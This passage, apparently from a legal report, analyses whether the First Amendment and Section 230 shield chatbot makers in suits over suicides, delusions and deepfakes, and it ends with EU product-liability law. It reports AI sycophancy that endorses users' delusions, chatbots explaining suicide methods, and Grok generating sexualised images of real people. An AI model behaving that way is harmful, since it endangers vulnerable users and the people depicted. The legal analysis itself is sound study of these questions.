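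Another weakness in Conway's reasoning is that she accepted that the case concerned users' rights but then looked for a human speaker. Calvert (2025), in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, had pointed out that relying on users' rights would let her avoid the question of who was speaking. The best precedent for that approach is Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request communist propaganda from abroad in writing before the post office would deliver it. The Court relied on the recipients' rights. Lamont shows that listeners can have rights even when the speaker has none, but because human beings had written the propaganda, it doesn't establish a right to receive words that nobody meant to say.

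### The scholars' disagreement

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Lemley, Henderson and Volokh (2023) are inclined to think that the First Amendment covers AI output. They accept that programs have no constitutional rights, but argue that the programs' creators may have a claim and that users' rights to speak and listen are probably more significant. For example, a user may express herself by asking a chatbot to help with a campaign leaflet, or seek information by asking it about history.

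Salib (2024) argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that when a chatbot writes something, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. A game designer can put her own story into software, but developers build language models to produce almost any text, including ideas the developers have never considered or would reject. Salib compares developers to parents, who don't speak through their children. He doesn't think users are speaking either, because they ask a chatbot for something they haven't thought of, much as they might ask a friend. A company's speech rights derive from the people in it, so in his view the company has no speech rights in the output.

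Salib still thinks AI output gets some protection. In his view, the First Amendment gives people a right to listen to speakers who have no rights of their own and to use tools that help them speak, but the government can regulate listening and tools more easily than speech itself. His main concern is that strict scrutiny would defeat laws against AI helping with weapons or cyberattacks, but his reasoning would also help a family suing over a suicide.

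The two sides therefore agree that users have an interest in receiving AI output but disagree about how strong that interest is. Salib's account fits a poem about trees better than a refusal to explain suicide methods. OpenAI may have no view on the poem, but its staff wrote a rule about such refusals and trained the model to follow it.

In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), two digital-rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argue that people express themselves when they select and label training data, set rules for a model's behaviour, rate its draft answers and write the system prompt. For example, a company could tell its raters to reward answers critical of abortion. The groups cite Turner Broadcasting v. FCC (1994), in which the Supreme Court recognised that cable companies express themselves by choosing channels, even though other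 people make the programmes. They took no position on whether Garcia should win.

Aswad describes scholars as still divided over both users' and creators' rights in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (2026). Lyons concludes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026) that many outputs are protected speech. Barthold argues in *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) that a government with power to decide what chatbots may say would be worse than the speech it was trying to prevent.

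The law professor Alexander Tsesis took the opposite view in *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI* (2026), a discussion published by Stanford Law School. He thinks the First Amendment exists to protect human expression and self-government, not the output of machines. Another speaker reminded him that the abolitionists defended the public's right to hear arguments as well as their own right to make them.

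### Damages as a restriction on speech

A damages award in a lawsuit between private parties can violate the First Amendment because a court enforces it. In New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), an Alabama jury awarded $500,000 to a city official over errors in a newspaper advertisement. The Supreme Court overturned the award and held that public officials can't recover for defamation unless the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In Snyder v. Phelps (2011), the Court threw out an award to a marine's father, who had sued church members for picketing near his son's funeral with hateful signs.

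Plaintiffs can reply that a law that applies to everyone isn't unconstitutional just because it affects speech. In Cohen v. Cowles Media (1991), newspapers had named a source after promising not to, and the Supreme Court let him seek damages under the ordinary law of promises. Product liability law also applies to everyone, including software companies. But the father in Snyder also sued under a general law, which prohibits intentionally causing emotional distress. The picketers he sued caused distress through what their signs said, whereas the newspapers in Cohen would have broken their promise whatever opinion the story expressed. Most chatbot claims are closer to Snyder in this respect, because the alleged harm comes from what the user read.

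Two California cases could matter more in San Francisco than Garcia does. In McCollum v. CBS (1988), a 19-year-old had shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records, and his parents sued Osbourne and his record company. An appeals court held that the First Amendment barred the suit. But the Supreme Court of California had earlier rejected a radio station's free-speech defence in Weirum, the case about a radio contest and reckless teenage drivers. The McCollum court distinguished Weirum partly because Osbourne had made his records years earlier and had not urged particular listeners on in real time. A chatbot responds directly to what one person has just said, so the families have a good argument that it is more like the radio contest.

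A court could also treat strict liability and negligence claims differently. In Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974), the Supreme Court barred states from imposing liability for defamation without fault but allowed private citizens to sue over careless falsehoods. If a California judge extended that rule to chatbots, the families would lose their strict liability claims but keep their negligence claims. However, courts have usually rejected negligence claims as well when plaintiffs have blamed films, records or broadcasts for violence or suicide.

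### The exceptions for incitement and other harmful speech

Under Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the government can punish speech as incitement only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. After a 14-year-old died imitating a dangerous practice described in a magazine, a federal appeals court in Herceg v. Hustler (1987) overturned a verdict for his family because the article was not incitement. OpenAI can argue that it never wanted anyone to die and that a chatbot has no intentions in the legal sense.

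Free-speech protection has exceptions besides incitement. Courts have let states punish some people who used words to help cause a suicide, as Massachusetts did with Michelle Carter. State v. Melchert-Dinkel (2014) involved a man who had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged people to kill themselves. Minnesota's highest court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld its ban on assisting suicide, even if the assistance consists only of words.

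The Minnesota distinction favours a claim that a chatbot explained a method to a user who had said he wanted to die, but not a claim that it merely expressed sympathy with his wish. Snyder may also protect these conversations less than political speech, because the Court stressed that the church's signs addressed public issues in a public place, while a chatbot's reply about one person's plan to die is private.

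A person who deliberately coached a teenager towards suicide could go to prison. If a chatbot wrote the same words and nobody had the intent the law requires, the output might receive more protection than a person's speech. Plaintiffs can argue from this that the whole framework assumes a human speaker. The companies can reply that courts could look at what their staff knew.

A Delaware defamation case shows how that might work. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes, and kept doing so after he repeatedly complained to the company. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the judge refused to dismiss the suit, rejecting Google's argument that Starbuck had not alleged the knowledge or recklessness that *Sullivan* requires. For that motion, Google assumed that an AI output "can be defamatory", and the judge did not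 decide whether it can.

In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, Volokh (2024) likewise thinks that AI output is probably protected but remains subject to defamation law and the other established exceptions. A company that keeps receiving warnings about a particular danger will find it harder to deny knowing about it, but knowing that some users will be harmed is still different from intending to harm them.

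### Which design decisions depend on content

FIRE rejects the idea that a plaintiff can avoid the First Amendment by challenging a product's design. It relies on Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard (2025), in which a federal judge in Illinois considered claims about addictive video games. The plaintiffs said the companies could have fixed the harmful features without changing any content. The judge compared this argument to forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers and claiming that the books' content was unaffected.

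Garcia had similarly argued that age checks, monthly fees and filters for obscene material were not speech and would not change how the company offered its alleged speech, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). That is plausible for the age checks and fees, but a filter controls which words the user can read.

A more useful question is how far a particular duty would control what a chatbot says. *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (Lyons, 2026) similarly focuses on a rule's aim and how enforcing it would affect speech. The table applies this approach to several design decisions. No court has ruled on the whole list, so the last column is a judgement about what existing cases suggest.

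| Duty on the company | Must a court read the replies to see whether the company complied? | Does it disfavour particular ideas? | Likely strength of the speech defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check users' ages | No | No, unless the teenage version bans subjects | Weak to moderate |
| Limit session length | No | No | Weak |
| Show a helpline number to a user in crisis | Only to see that the number appeared | No, it adds information | Fairly weak |
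| Reduce sycophancy | Yes | Not necessarily | Uncertain |
| Withhold suicide methods | Yes | It withholds instructions, not opinions | Moderate |
| Refuse to discuss suicide | Yes | Yes | Strong |

A limit on session length restricts speech, but it applies whatever the topic of conversation, so a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny and ask whether the limit was longer or shorter than safety required.

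Age checks are more complicated. In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check ages, partly because children have no right to see that material. But chatbots also produce material that children do have a right to read, such as help with homework. Brown makes it hard to keep minors away from speech merely because adults think it unsuitable. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues that banning AI companions for minors would fail strict scrutiny. A duty to give teenagers safer default settings would restrict less speech than a ban and be easier to defend.

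Sycophancy is the hardest to classify. An expert has to read a chatbot's replies to find it, but she doesn't have to decide which opinions are correct. She can ask each question twice, once as a user who leans towards yes and once as a user who leans towards no, and count how often the chatbot agrees both times. If retraining cut that count from 300 in 1,000 questions to 100, she could show that the chatbot had become less sycophantic.

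The difficulty returns when a family has to connect the chatbot's general tendency to please users to one person's conversations. Suppose a user believed that God was sending her messages, and the chatbot agreed. Jurors who think it should have disagreed may be judging her religion as well as the product. A judge could reduce that risk by asking them to focus on whether the chatbot changed its answers to please her, but they would still have to decide whether its agreement harmed her.

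### A bleak conversation with an adult

Suppose a 40-year-old man asks a chatbot for the best philosophical case that life is not worth living. It explains Arthur Schopenhauer's pessimism and David Benatar's argument that coming into existence is always a harm, along with the usual objections. It doesn't describe suicide methods or encourage suicide, and he gives no sign of being in danger. Months later he dies by suicide, and his family argues that a safer chatbot would have declined to discuss the subject.

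This claim should fail. An age check would have let him in, and a session limit would only have interrupted him. The family's complaint is about the ideas, which he could have found in any good library. If the family won, jurors would in effect decide which philosophy is too bleak for adults. Even under Salib's weaker protection for listeners, a duty to withhold the subject from every adult would probably restrict far more than necessary.

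The family would have a better claim if the chatbot had changed its assessment of the pessimists' arguments to suit the user's mood, calling them weak when he was cheerful and unanswerable when he was miserable. The family could challenge that tendency without asking the company to stop the chatbot from discussing Schopenhauer.

The result could also change if he had said that he planned to die that night and asked whether Schopenhauer was right about him. The same sentences would then be a reply to someone in known danger. A duty to respond to that danger would still affect what the chatbot said, but it would depend on what this user had disclosed, and the chatbot could still discuss the subject with everyone else. The table's last row therefore covers two different duties, and the speech defence is much weaker against the one that applies only when a user is in crisis.

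Mathias Habib, the Lebanese 15-year-old who died after discussing philosophy with ChatGPT, may not have had a First Amendment right to receive its replies. Salib notes that the amendment protects people in the United States and American citizens abroad, but not most other people. If Mathias was not an American citizen, OpenAI may be unable to rely on that right. It would then have to claim a right of its own, or argue that changing the model would also restrict what its American users could read.

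### When trained values are both expression and design

CDT and EFF call certain developer choices expressive, and the families' defect claims target almost the same choices. A company that trains a model's values more deliberately strengthens both the free-speech argument and the defect claims.

A company that releases a model trained only to predict text can hardly claim that the replies express its views, and a plaintiff would have trouble finding a design decision to challenge other than the release itself. A company has a much better claim to be expressing something if it writes a long statement of values and retrains its model until, say, 99% of test replies follow it. But it has then also given the plaintiff a written plan, records of the training and evidence that every user received a model built to that plan.

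The product liability question of whether a behaviour has a common plan behind it is separate from the First Amendment question of whether that plan conveys ideas. *Dungeons & Dragons*, for example, was both carefully designed and full of ideas. A plaintiff who proves that a chatbot's values are part of its design meets one requirement of her claim, but the same evidence may help the company's constitutional defence.

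Garcia faced this problem. In her complaint, she accused the defendants of designing, training and controlling every character, and FIRE quoted this to show that people were expressing themselves. But according to Law360, when she opposed the speech defence she described an unpredictable system that its makers could not fully examine, let alone control. The two positions are compatible if developers control a model's general tendencies but not its exact sentences. The company could then cite Turner, because a cable operator doesn't control every sentence on its channels either.

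Much therefore depends on whether the company intended the behaviour. FIRE says that training teaches a model to construct the outputs its developer intends, but OpenAI did not intend the sycophancy of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which went against the company's own rules. It would be odd for OpenAI to defend that flattery as its message. OpenAI could still rely on users' right to receive the replies, though few users had asked for a chatbot that always agreed with them.

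OpenAI's instruction to keep talking to people in distress is different, because staff wrote it on purpose and could defend it as a view about how to treat such people. It is also one of the easier decisions for the Raines to prove. The speech defence may therefore be stronger where there is clear evidence of deliberate design than where training had an effect nobody wanted. A company that claims the replies as its own expression could also weaken its defence under Section 230.

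### Speech arguments in the 2026 cases

OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defense in a suit by Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting. Joshi told the federal court in October that the First Amendment can't protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No ruling was known by early December 2026. Conway's order doesn't bind the judge in Joshi's case.

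Joshi's proposed designs would affect speech in different ways. A duty to refuse factual questions about guns or past shootings would restrict information that the public can lawfully read. OpenAI's speech defence should be weaker against a duty to notice a threatening pattern and alert someone, because that duty would not change the chatbot's answers. OpenAI could still argue that users would ask fewer questions if they knew the company might report them.

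Google is defending a suit in San Jose by a father who blames its chatbot for his son's suicide. In May it argued that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). This product liability argument could make a later speech defence harder, because stressing that the replies change with every conversation makes them look less like something the company decided to say.

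In 2026 a regional court in Munich answered the question more directly than Conway did. It ordered Google to stop spreading false claims in its AI-written search summaries and held that free-speech rights don't cover such statements because an algorithm produces them, Security Management reports. Google said it would appeal. The ruling has no force in the United States, where the First Amendment generally protects speech more strongly than German law does.

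National Law Review expects that the court in the coordinated ChatGPT cases will have to address the speech defence at some point. Judge Schulman has to follow McCollum and Weirum where they apply, so he may have to decide whether ChatGPT's replies to a suicidal user are more like a record made years earlier, as in McCollum, or a live broadcast urging particular listeners to act, as in Weirum.

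## Whether Section 230 shields chatbot makers

Like the First Amendment, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 could defeat a family's claim. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is the main reason a person defamed in a Facebook post generally can't sue Facebook. If Section 230 covered ChatGPT's replies, OpenAI could defeat many state-law claims about them, even if the evidence of a defect were strong.

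Congress passed Section 230 after a New York court ruled in 1995 that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a service that removed nothing would have faced less risk of liability than one that moderated posts.

### The elements of the immunity

Section 230(c)(1) says that no provider of an "interactive computer service" shall be treated as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Courts usually divide this into three elements, and a company needs all of them:

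1. The company provides or uses an interactive computer service.
2. The claim treats the company as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. Another information content provider supplied that information.

OpenAI can probably meet the first element, because the definition covers services that connect many users to a server. The third element is its main problem. Section 230(f)(3) defines an information content provider as any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". Two parties can therefore be providers of the same text, so the user's contribution to a reply doesn't protect OpenAI if OpenAI was also partly responsible for it.

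Section 230 applies to information from another "information content provider," which it defines as a person or entity. ChatGPT is neither, so OpenAI can't name its own model as the other provider. It has to name the user, or the people whose writing the model learned from or retrieved.

### The material contribution test

Read literally, the phrase "in part" could eliminate the immunity, because almost every website does something to its users' posts. The Ninth Circuit read the phrase more narrowly in Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008). Roommates.com matched people who wanted to share a home. It required them to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would live with children, and it used the answers to decide which listings each person saw. It also gave them a blank box for comments.

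The court held that a website helps develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". Roommates.com had done so with its compulsory questions and filtering. It kept its immunity for discriminatory comments that users wrote in the blank box, because it had not asked for them. The court also said that a company can offer a "neutral tool", such as an ordinary search engine, without becoming responsible for what people do with it.

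Roommates.com lost the immunity, but four years later the same court ruled in its favour because the housing laws didn't apply to choosing a roommate.

### The argument against immunity

The simplest argument against immunity is that the model composes the reply, and nobody posted those words beforehand. OpenAI chose the training data, the reward signals and the system prompt, so it can hardly deny being responsible "in part" for the reply. If a reply is dangerous because the model explained a suicide method or endorsed a delusion, OpenAI contributed much more to the harm than Roommates.com did by asking questions.

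Senator Ron Wyden and former congressman Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, told The Washington Post in 2023 that it doesn't protect what chatbots create. Courts give little weight to what legislators say decades after a vote, but Cox's reasoning relies on the definition Congress enacted.

In February 2023, the Supreme Court heard Gonzalez v. Google, a case about YouTube's recommendation of terrorist videos. During the argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch observed that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and said that Section 230 does not protect this. But he then asked the lawyer to assume he was right, so the remark was the premise of a question. The Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

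### The argument for immunity

Gorsuch took his list of verbs from the statute, and a company can cite the same list in its defense. The statute's definition of an interactive computer service includes providers of software that can "digest", "reorganize" or "translate" content, so Congress expected some services to transform other people's words and keep their protection. A company could describe a language model as software that does this with a vast amount of text.

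The company can also blame the user's prompt. ChatGPT generally writes only when prompted, and a user who asks it to turn a libel about his neighbour into a poem has supplied the libel himself. Elon Musk's company xAI likewise blames a user of its chatbot Grok in a lawsuit covered by The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. xAI alleges that he "designed misleading prompts to circumvent Grok's built-in safeguards" and used the tool to sexualise photographs of real people.

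The neutral-tool argument draws on Dyroff v. Ultimate Software (2019). A website's software recommended a heroin discussion group to a young man and emailed him when someone answered his post. He bought heroin containing fentanyl from another user and died. The Ninth Circuit found the website immune because its software treated every subject alike. A chatbot company could argue that its model likewise uses the same process to answer everyone.

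Another argument for immunity is practical. Without it, a chatbot company might refuse harmless requests to avoid being sued. Courts have worried that websites, unable to check millions of posts, would delete lawful ones for the same reason.

These arguments for immunity are strongest when the prompt already contains the harmful material, which it usually doesn't. When someone asks how much of a medicine is dangerous, for example, the model supplies the number. The training data is an even weaker basis for immunity, because a reply rarely repeats any identifiable author's work. Similarly, a novelist who learned to write from other people's books is still responsible for her novel. The practical argument for immunity is also weaker for chatbots than for websites, because a developer can retrain its model, while a website has no similar control over what its users write.

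Sycophancy is a harder case. If a user already believes that her neighbours are spying on her and the chatbot agrees, OpenAI can say that the delusion came from her. But she blames the agreement for making her worse, and that came only from the chatbot.

### The closest ruling: Bouck v. Meta

A federal judge in California considered a closely related question in March 2026. People who had lost money in a scheme to inflate the price of Chinese penny stocks sued Meta over the advertisements that drew them in. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which generates new text and images to promote an advertiser's message.

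The judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. According to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, he accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' inspiration, but reasoned that the language was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed a companion case, Suddeth v. Meta, whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' own ads. He treated those algorithms as neutral tools, citing Dyroff.

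If that reasoning is right, the families suing OpenAI have a stronger case than the investors did. The scammers told Meta's tool what kind of false promise they wanted, whereas a person in crisis may have asked for nothing harmful. Judge Richard Seeborg, who ruled in the Meta case, is also hearing the Lyons case about Stein-Erik Soelberg's death, so OpenAI would have to persuade him that its case differs from Meta's.

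Bouck is a limited precedent. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter stress that the ruling came on a motion to dismiss, before any findings of fact. The investors also lost in June. After they argued that Meta helped write the false statements, Seeborg held that theirs was really a securities fraud case, which a federal statute barred them from bringing under state law. Chatbot plaintiffs face a similar problem. The more they insist that the harmful words are OpenAI's own, the more easily OpenAI can answer that words aren't a product or that the First Amendment protects them.

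### Four kinds of output

Suppose someone posts on a forum that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat, and a chatbot user later eats one. Whether Section 230 applies depends on how the false claim reached the user.

If the chatbot searched the web and quoted the post exactly, the company has a strong defence, because courts have long protected search engines that display extracts. In O'Kroley v. Fastcase (2016), Google's extract from a list of court cases showed a man's name just after the words "indecency with a child", which came from a different case. The appeals court found Google immune even though the shortened text gave a false impression.

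A summary is a harder case because the model chooses new words. The company could cite Marshall's Locksmith v. Google (2019), in which dishonest locksmiths gave false locations, which search engines turned into map pins. The appeals court held that this conversion did not make the search engines responsible for the falsehood. A summary that accurately repeats the forum's error looks similar. But if the post said "do not eat" and the summary left out "not", the model introduced the danger. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) discusses a comparable mixture of user and AI content on X, where people ask Grok to judge whether viral videos posted by other users are real.

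On an app such as Character.AI, a user might create a mushroom forager who thinks everything in the woods is edible, and publish the character for others to talk to. The character's greeting is information provided by the user, so the company should be immune for displaying it. The model writes the character's later replies, and the company's defence for those is strongest if the user's instructions called for the false advice, although even that might not be enough under Seeborg's approach in Bouck.

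Finally, the user might send a photograph and ask whether the mushroom is safe, and the model might generate a "yes" without consulting any source. The user supplied the picture and the question, but the answer did not come from any other person.

| Output | Source of the harmful part | Does Section 230 probably apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation from a web page | The page's author | Yes |
| Summary that repeats the page's error | Mostly the page's author | Uncertain |
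| Summary that introduces an error | The model | Probably not |
| Greeting that a user wrote for a character | The user | Yes |
| Later lines in that character's voice | Usually the model | Probably not |
| Free reply | The model | Very unlikely |

The conversations at issue in the coordinated ChatGPT cases consist mostly of free replies.

### How design claims avoid the statute

A plaintiff can also argue that her claim doesn't treat the company as a publisher. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), the parents of two young men killed in a high-speed crash blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. They alleged that many users expected a reward for going faster than 100 miles an hour. The Ninth Circuit rejected Snap's Section 230 defence because the parents were suing Snap as a product designer. Snap had made the filter itself and could have removed it without editing anybody's posts.

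Anderson v. TikTok (2024) reached a similar result through different reasoning. TikTok had recommended that a ten-year-old girl watch a video of a dangerous challenge, and she died attempting it. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and nearby states, held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech and so not information from someone else. The judges suggested that the answer might have been different if she had searched for the video.

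Other courts have held that plaintiffs cannot avoid the statute by presenting a claim about content as a claim about design. In M.P. v. Meta (2025), the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting alleged that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised the killer. The Fourth Circuit held that arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them. In Doe v. Grindr (2025), a 15-year-old who had claimed to be an adult was sexually assaulted by men he met through the dating app. The Ninth Circuit distinguished Lemmon because Grindr could have met the proposed duty only by policing what its users communicated.

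In both cases, the harm involved something another person had posted or sent. A typical ChatGPT conversation involves no such person, so the families may not need to rely on Lemmon. The design argument matters more for mixed products such as Character.AI, and as a fallback if a court decides that users or web authors provided the harmful text.

Doe v. Grindr could still help OpenAI against a proposed duty to scan users' messages for signs of danger and alert someone, because those messages are information that users provide. The plaintiffs can answer with Doe v. Internet Brands (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit allowed a woman to sue a networking site for failing to warn her about two men who used it to find victims. A warning would not have required the site to remove or change any post. Similarly, requiring OpenAI to alert a parent would not make it liable for publishing what the child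 wrote.

### Recent rulings in the social media cases

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who handles the federal social media addiction cases, has applied Section 230 feature by feature. In 2023 she let claims about weak age checks and parental controls proceed, but barred claims that the platforms should have limited session length by default, because that would restrict the display of users' posts. Her reasoning about session limits doesn't transfer easily to ChatGPT, because ending a chatbot conversation doesn't restrict anyone else's posts.

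Meta tried to appeal some of her later rulings immediately, but the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal in August 2026 in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). The judges held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not a right to avoid being sued, so a company that loses on the point must normally wait until the case ends to appeal. Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230 stories*, on the website Techdirt, object that the statute's main value was in ending bad cases early. Under the ruling, a chatbot company that loses a Section 230 motion in a western federal court would usually face discovery before it could appeal.

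In June, Meta also invoked Section 230 when it asked the Los Angeles judge to overturn the March 2026 verdict in K.G.M. Meta argued that the plaintiff was addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. OpenAI could not easily make that argument about someone attached to ChatGPT. In another California state court, a judge tentatively rejected TikTok's Section 230 defence to the state's claims about addictive features, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026).

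Section 230 sometimes defeats claims about a company's promises of safety. A federal judge dismissed a suit accusing Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe while it carried scam apps, though the plaintiffs may amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. But in Estate of Bride v. Yolo (2024), the Ninth Circuit let users sue an anonymous messaging app for breaking its promise to unmask bullies. The state attorneys general suing OpenAI are in a better position than either group of plaintiffs, since their main accusation concerns OpenAI's promises about its own chatbot.

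### The conflict between authorship and immunity

A chatbot company that invokes the First Amendment may argue that the replies are its own expression. If so, it is at least partly responsible for creating them and can't claim Section 230 protection for them as someone else's information. In Anderson, the Third Circuit reasoned similarly from Moody v. NetChoice that if choosing posts is a platform's own expression, TikTok could be held responsible for its choice.

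A company can try to avoid the conflict by relying on its users' right to receive the replies, as Character Technologies did in Garcia. Goldman points out that this let the company avoid saying who published the words, so it could still deny being the publisher in other disputes. American courts also generally let defendants plead inconsistent defences, though a judge or jury may find them unconvincing together.

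A social media company can sometimes argue consistently that Section 230 protects it because users wrote the posts, and that the First Amendment protects its choice of which posts to show. A newspaper likewise expresses itself by choosing which readers' letters to print. In 2025 a New York appeals court considered claims that social media had radicalised the man who murdered ten people at a Buffalo supermarket. The majority described the companies' position as "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose", because either Section 230 or the First Amendment protected their algorithms. That reasoning doesn't apply as neatly to a chatbot's free-form reply, because the company isn't selecting something a user wrote. The First Amendment might still protect the reply, but Section 230 probably wouldn't. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* asks whether features that generate new content could lose both protections.

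Opponents of AI companies can contradict themselves too. Minnesota has banned tools that generate realistic nude images of identifiable people, and xAI is challenging the ban on free-speech grounds. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues, quoting *Dyroff* on "tools", that xAI has no speech of its own at stake because Grok's image generator merely helps users create content. If a court adopted that description, xAI could cite it when sued by a woman depicted in an image, and argue that the user was the sole creator.

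The families suing OpenAI can avoid this problem because Section 230(f)(3) defines a content provider by responsibility for creating information, not by intent to express something. OpenAI could be responsible for a flattering reply that its training made likely, even if nobody at the company intended any message.

### What chatbot companies have pleaded

Character Technologies' motion to dismiss in Garcia relied on defences other than Section 230, so Judge Conway's order doesn't decide whether the statute applies.

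OpenAI listed Section 230 among its defences in its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint, according to NBC News. Defendants often list every defence they might want later, so the filing doesn't show how heavily OpenAI will rely on this one. According to National Law Review, the defence is highly unlikely to succeed in the coordinated cases. No ruling on it in those cases had come to light by early December 2026.

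An earlier case against OpenAI also left the question open. Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, sued for defamation after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false report that someone had accused Walters of embezzlement. OpenAI won in 2025, but on ordinary defamation grounds.

### The suits over Grok's images

The Grok controversy could have produced the first direct answer on whether a generative model is a creator or a host, but so far it hasn't. In *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, Swift (2026) noted in January that courts had yet to decide the question and doubted that the controversy would necessarily settle it.

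Users of X could tag Grok under someone's photograph and ask it to remove her clothes, and Grok would post the result publicly. A woman sued xAI over such images on 23 January 2026, and her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes the deepfakes as "created by Grok". By autumn the case had four plaintiffs. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) describes disputes over moving the case to Texas, pausing it and keeping the plaintiffs anonymous. The judge has since refused to pause or move it, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports that a New York judge declined to halt another suit's transfer to Texas.

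Under the material contribution test, xAI has a better argument than OpenAI does in suicide cases, because the user asked for what made the image unlawful. But the user supplied only an instruction, and Grok drew the body. The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued in November (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). They allege that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). If they can prove it, xAI will struggle to argue that Grok is a neutral tool.

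The Minnesota challenge hasn't settled the question either. In September a federal judge let the state enforce its nudification ban while the case continued (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026), but an appeals court then put the law on hold (CBS News, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*). X did invoke Section 230 against a separate Minnesota law on election deepfakes, and a judge rejected that claim (MediaPost, *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*), but that law concerned people who share deepfakes rather than the company whose model makes them.

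### Bills to exclude AI

In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed a company's immunity for any claim based on its use or provision of generative AI. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a formal vote that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected. In late 2025, Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin led a broader bill that would repeal Section 230 after two years. No bill of either kind is known to have become law by early December 2026.

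Hawley and Blumenthal's wording would hardly change the likely result for a reply the model composes freely. It would matter more for quotations and summaries, because a search company could lose its protection for an accurate extract merely by using generative AI to select it. A narrower bill could remove protection only for text the model composed, but courts would still have to decide how much rewording turns a quotation into the model's own composition.

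A new exclusion might also come too late for the families already suing. Courts generally presume that a statute creating new liability doesn't apply to past events unless Congress clearly says so. OpenAI could also argue that the bills imply existing law protects chatbots, since Congress would otherwise have no immunity to remove. That argument is weak because legislators often propose bills to clarify uncertain law, and courts rarely give much weight to a bill that failed.

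## Statutes that change the test

Legislatures can settle some of the questions that American judges are still arguing over. The European Union has made software a product by statute. California has abolished one defence for AI companies and created a separate claim about companion chatbots. A bill in Congress would make AI systems products nationwide, but it has not passed.

### Software as a product in the European Union

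The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces an EU law from 1985. Even a careful manufacturer has to pay for harm caused by its defective product, as under American strict liability. The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected the date in May 2026 because the original wording, "after 9 December", left products launched on that day under neither law.

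Article 4 lists software as a product, even when a company supplies it free of charge. The directive's recitals don't bind courts but help them interpret the articles. In the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the text of the same law before official publication, recital 13 covers cloud software and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as "a software-based service" would therefore be a poor defence in Europe.

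The same recital excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. The EU's highest court had already made that distinction in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the columnist meant minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

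A chatbot company could argue that a wrong answer about a mushroom is information too. But under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" would remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. The recital fits a claim about a trained tendency, such as flattery, better than a claim about one false fact. Europe could therefore see a narrower version of the American dispute over design and ideas.

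### The safety a person is entitled to expect

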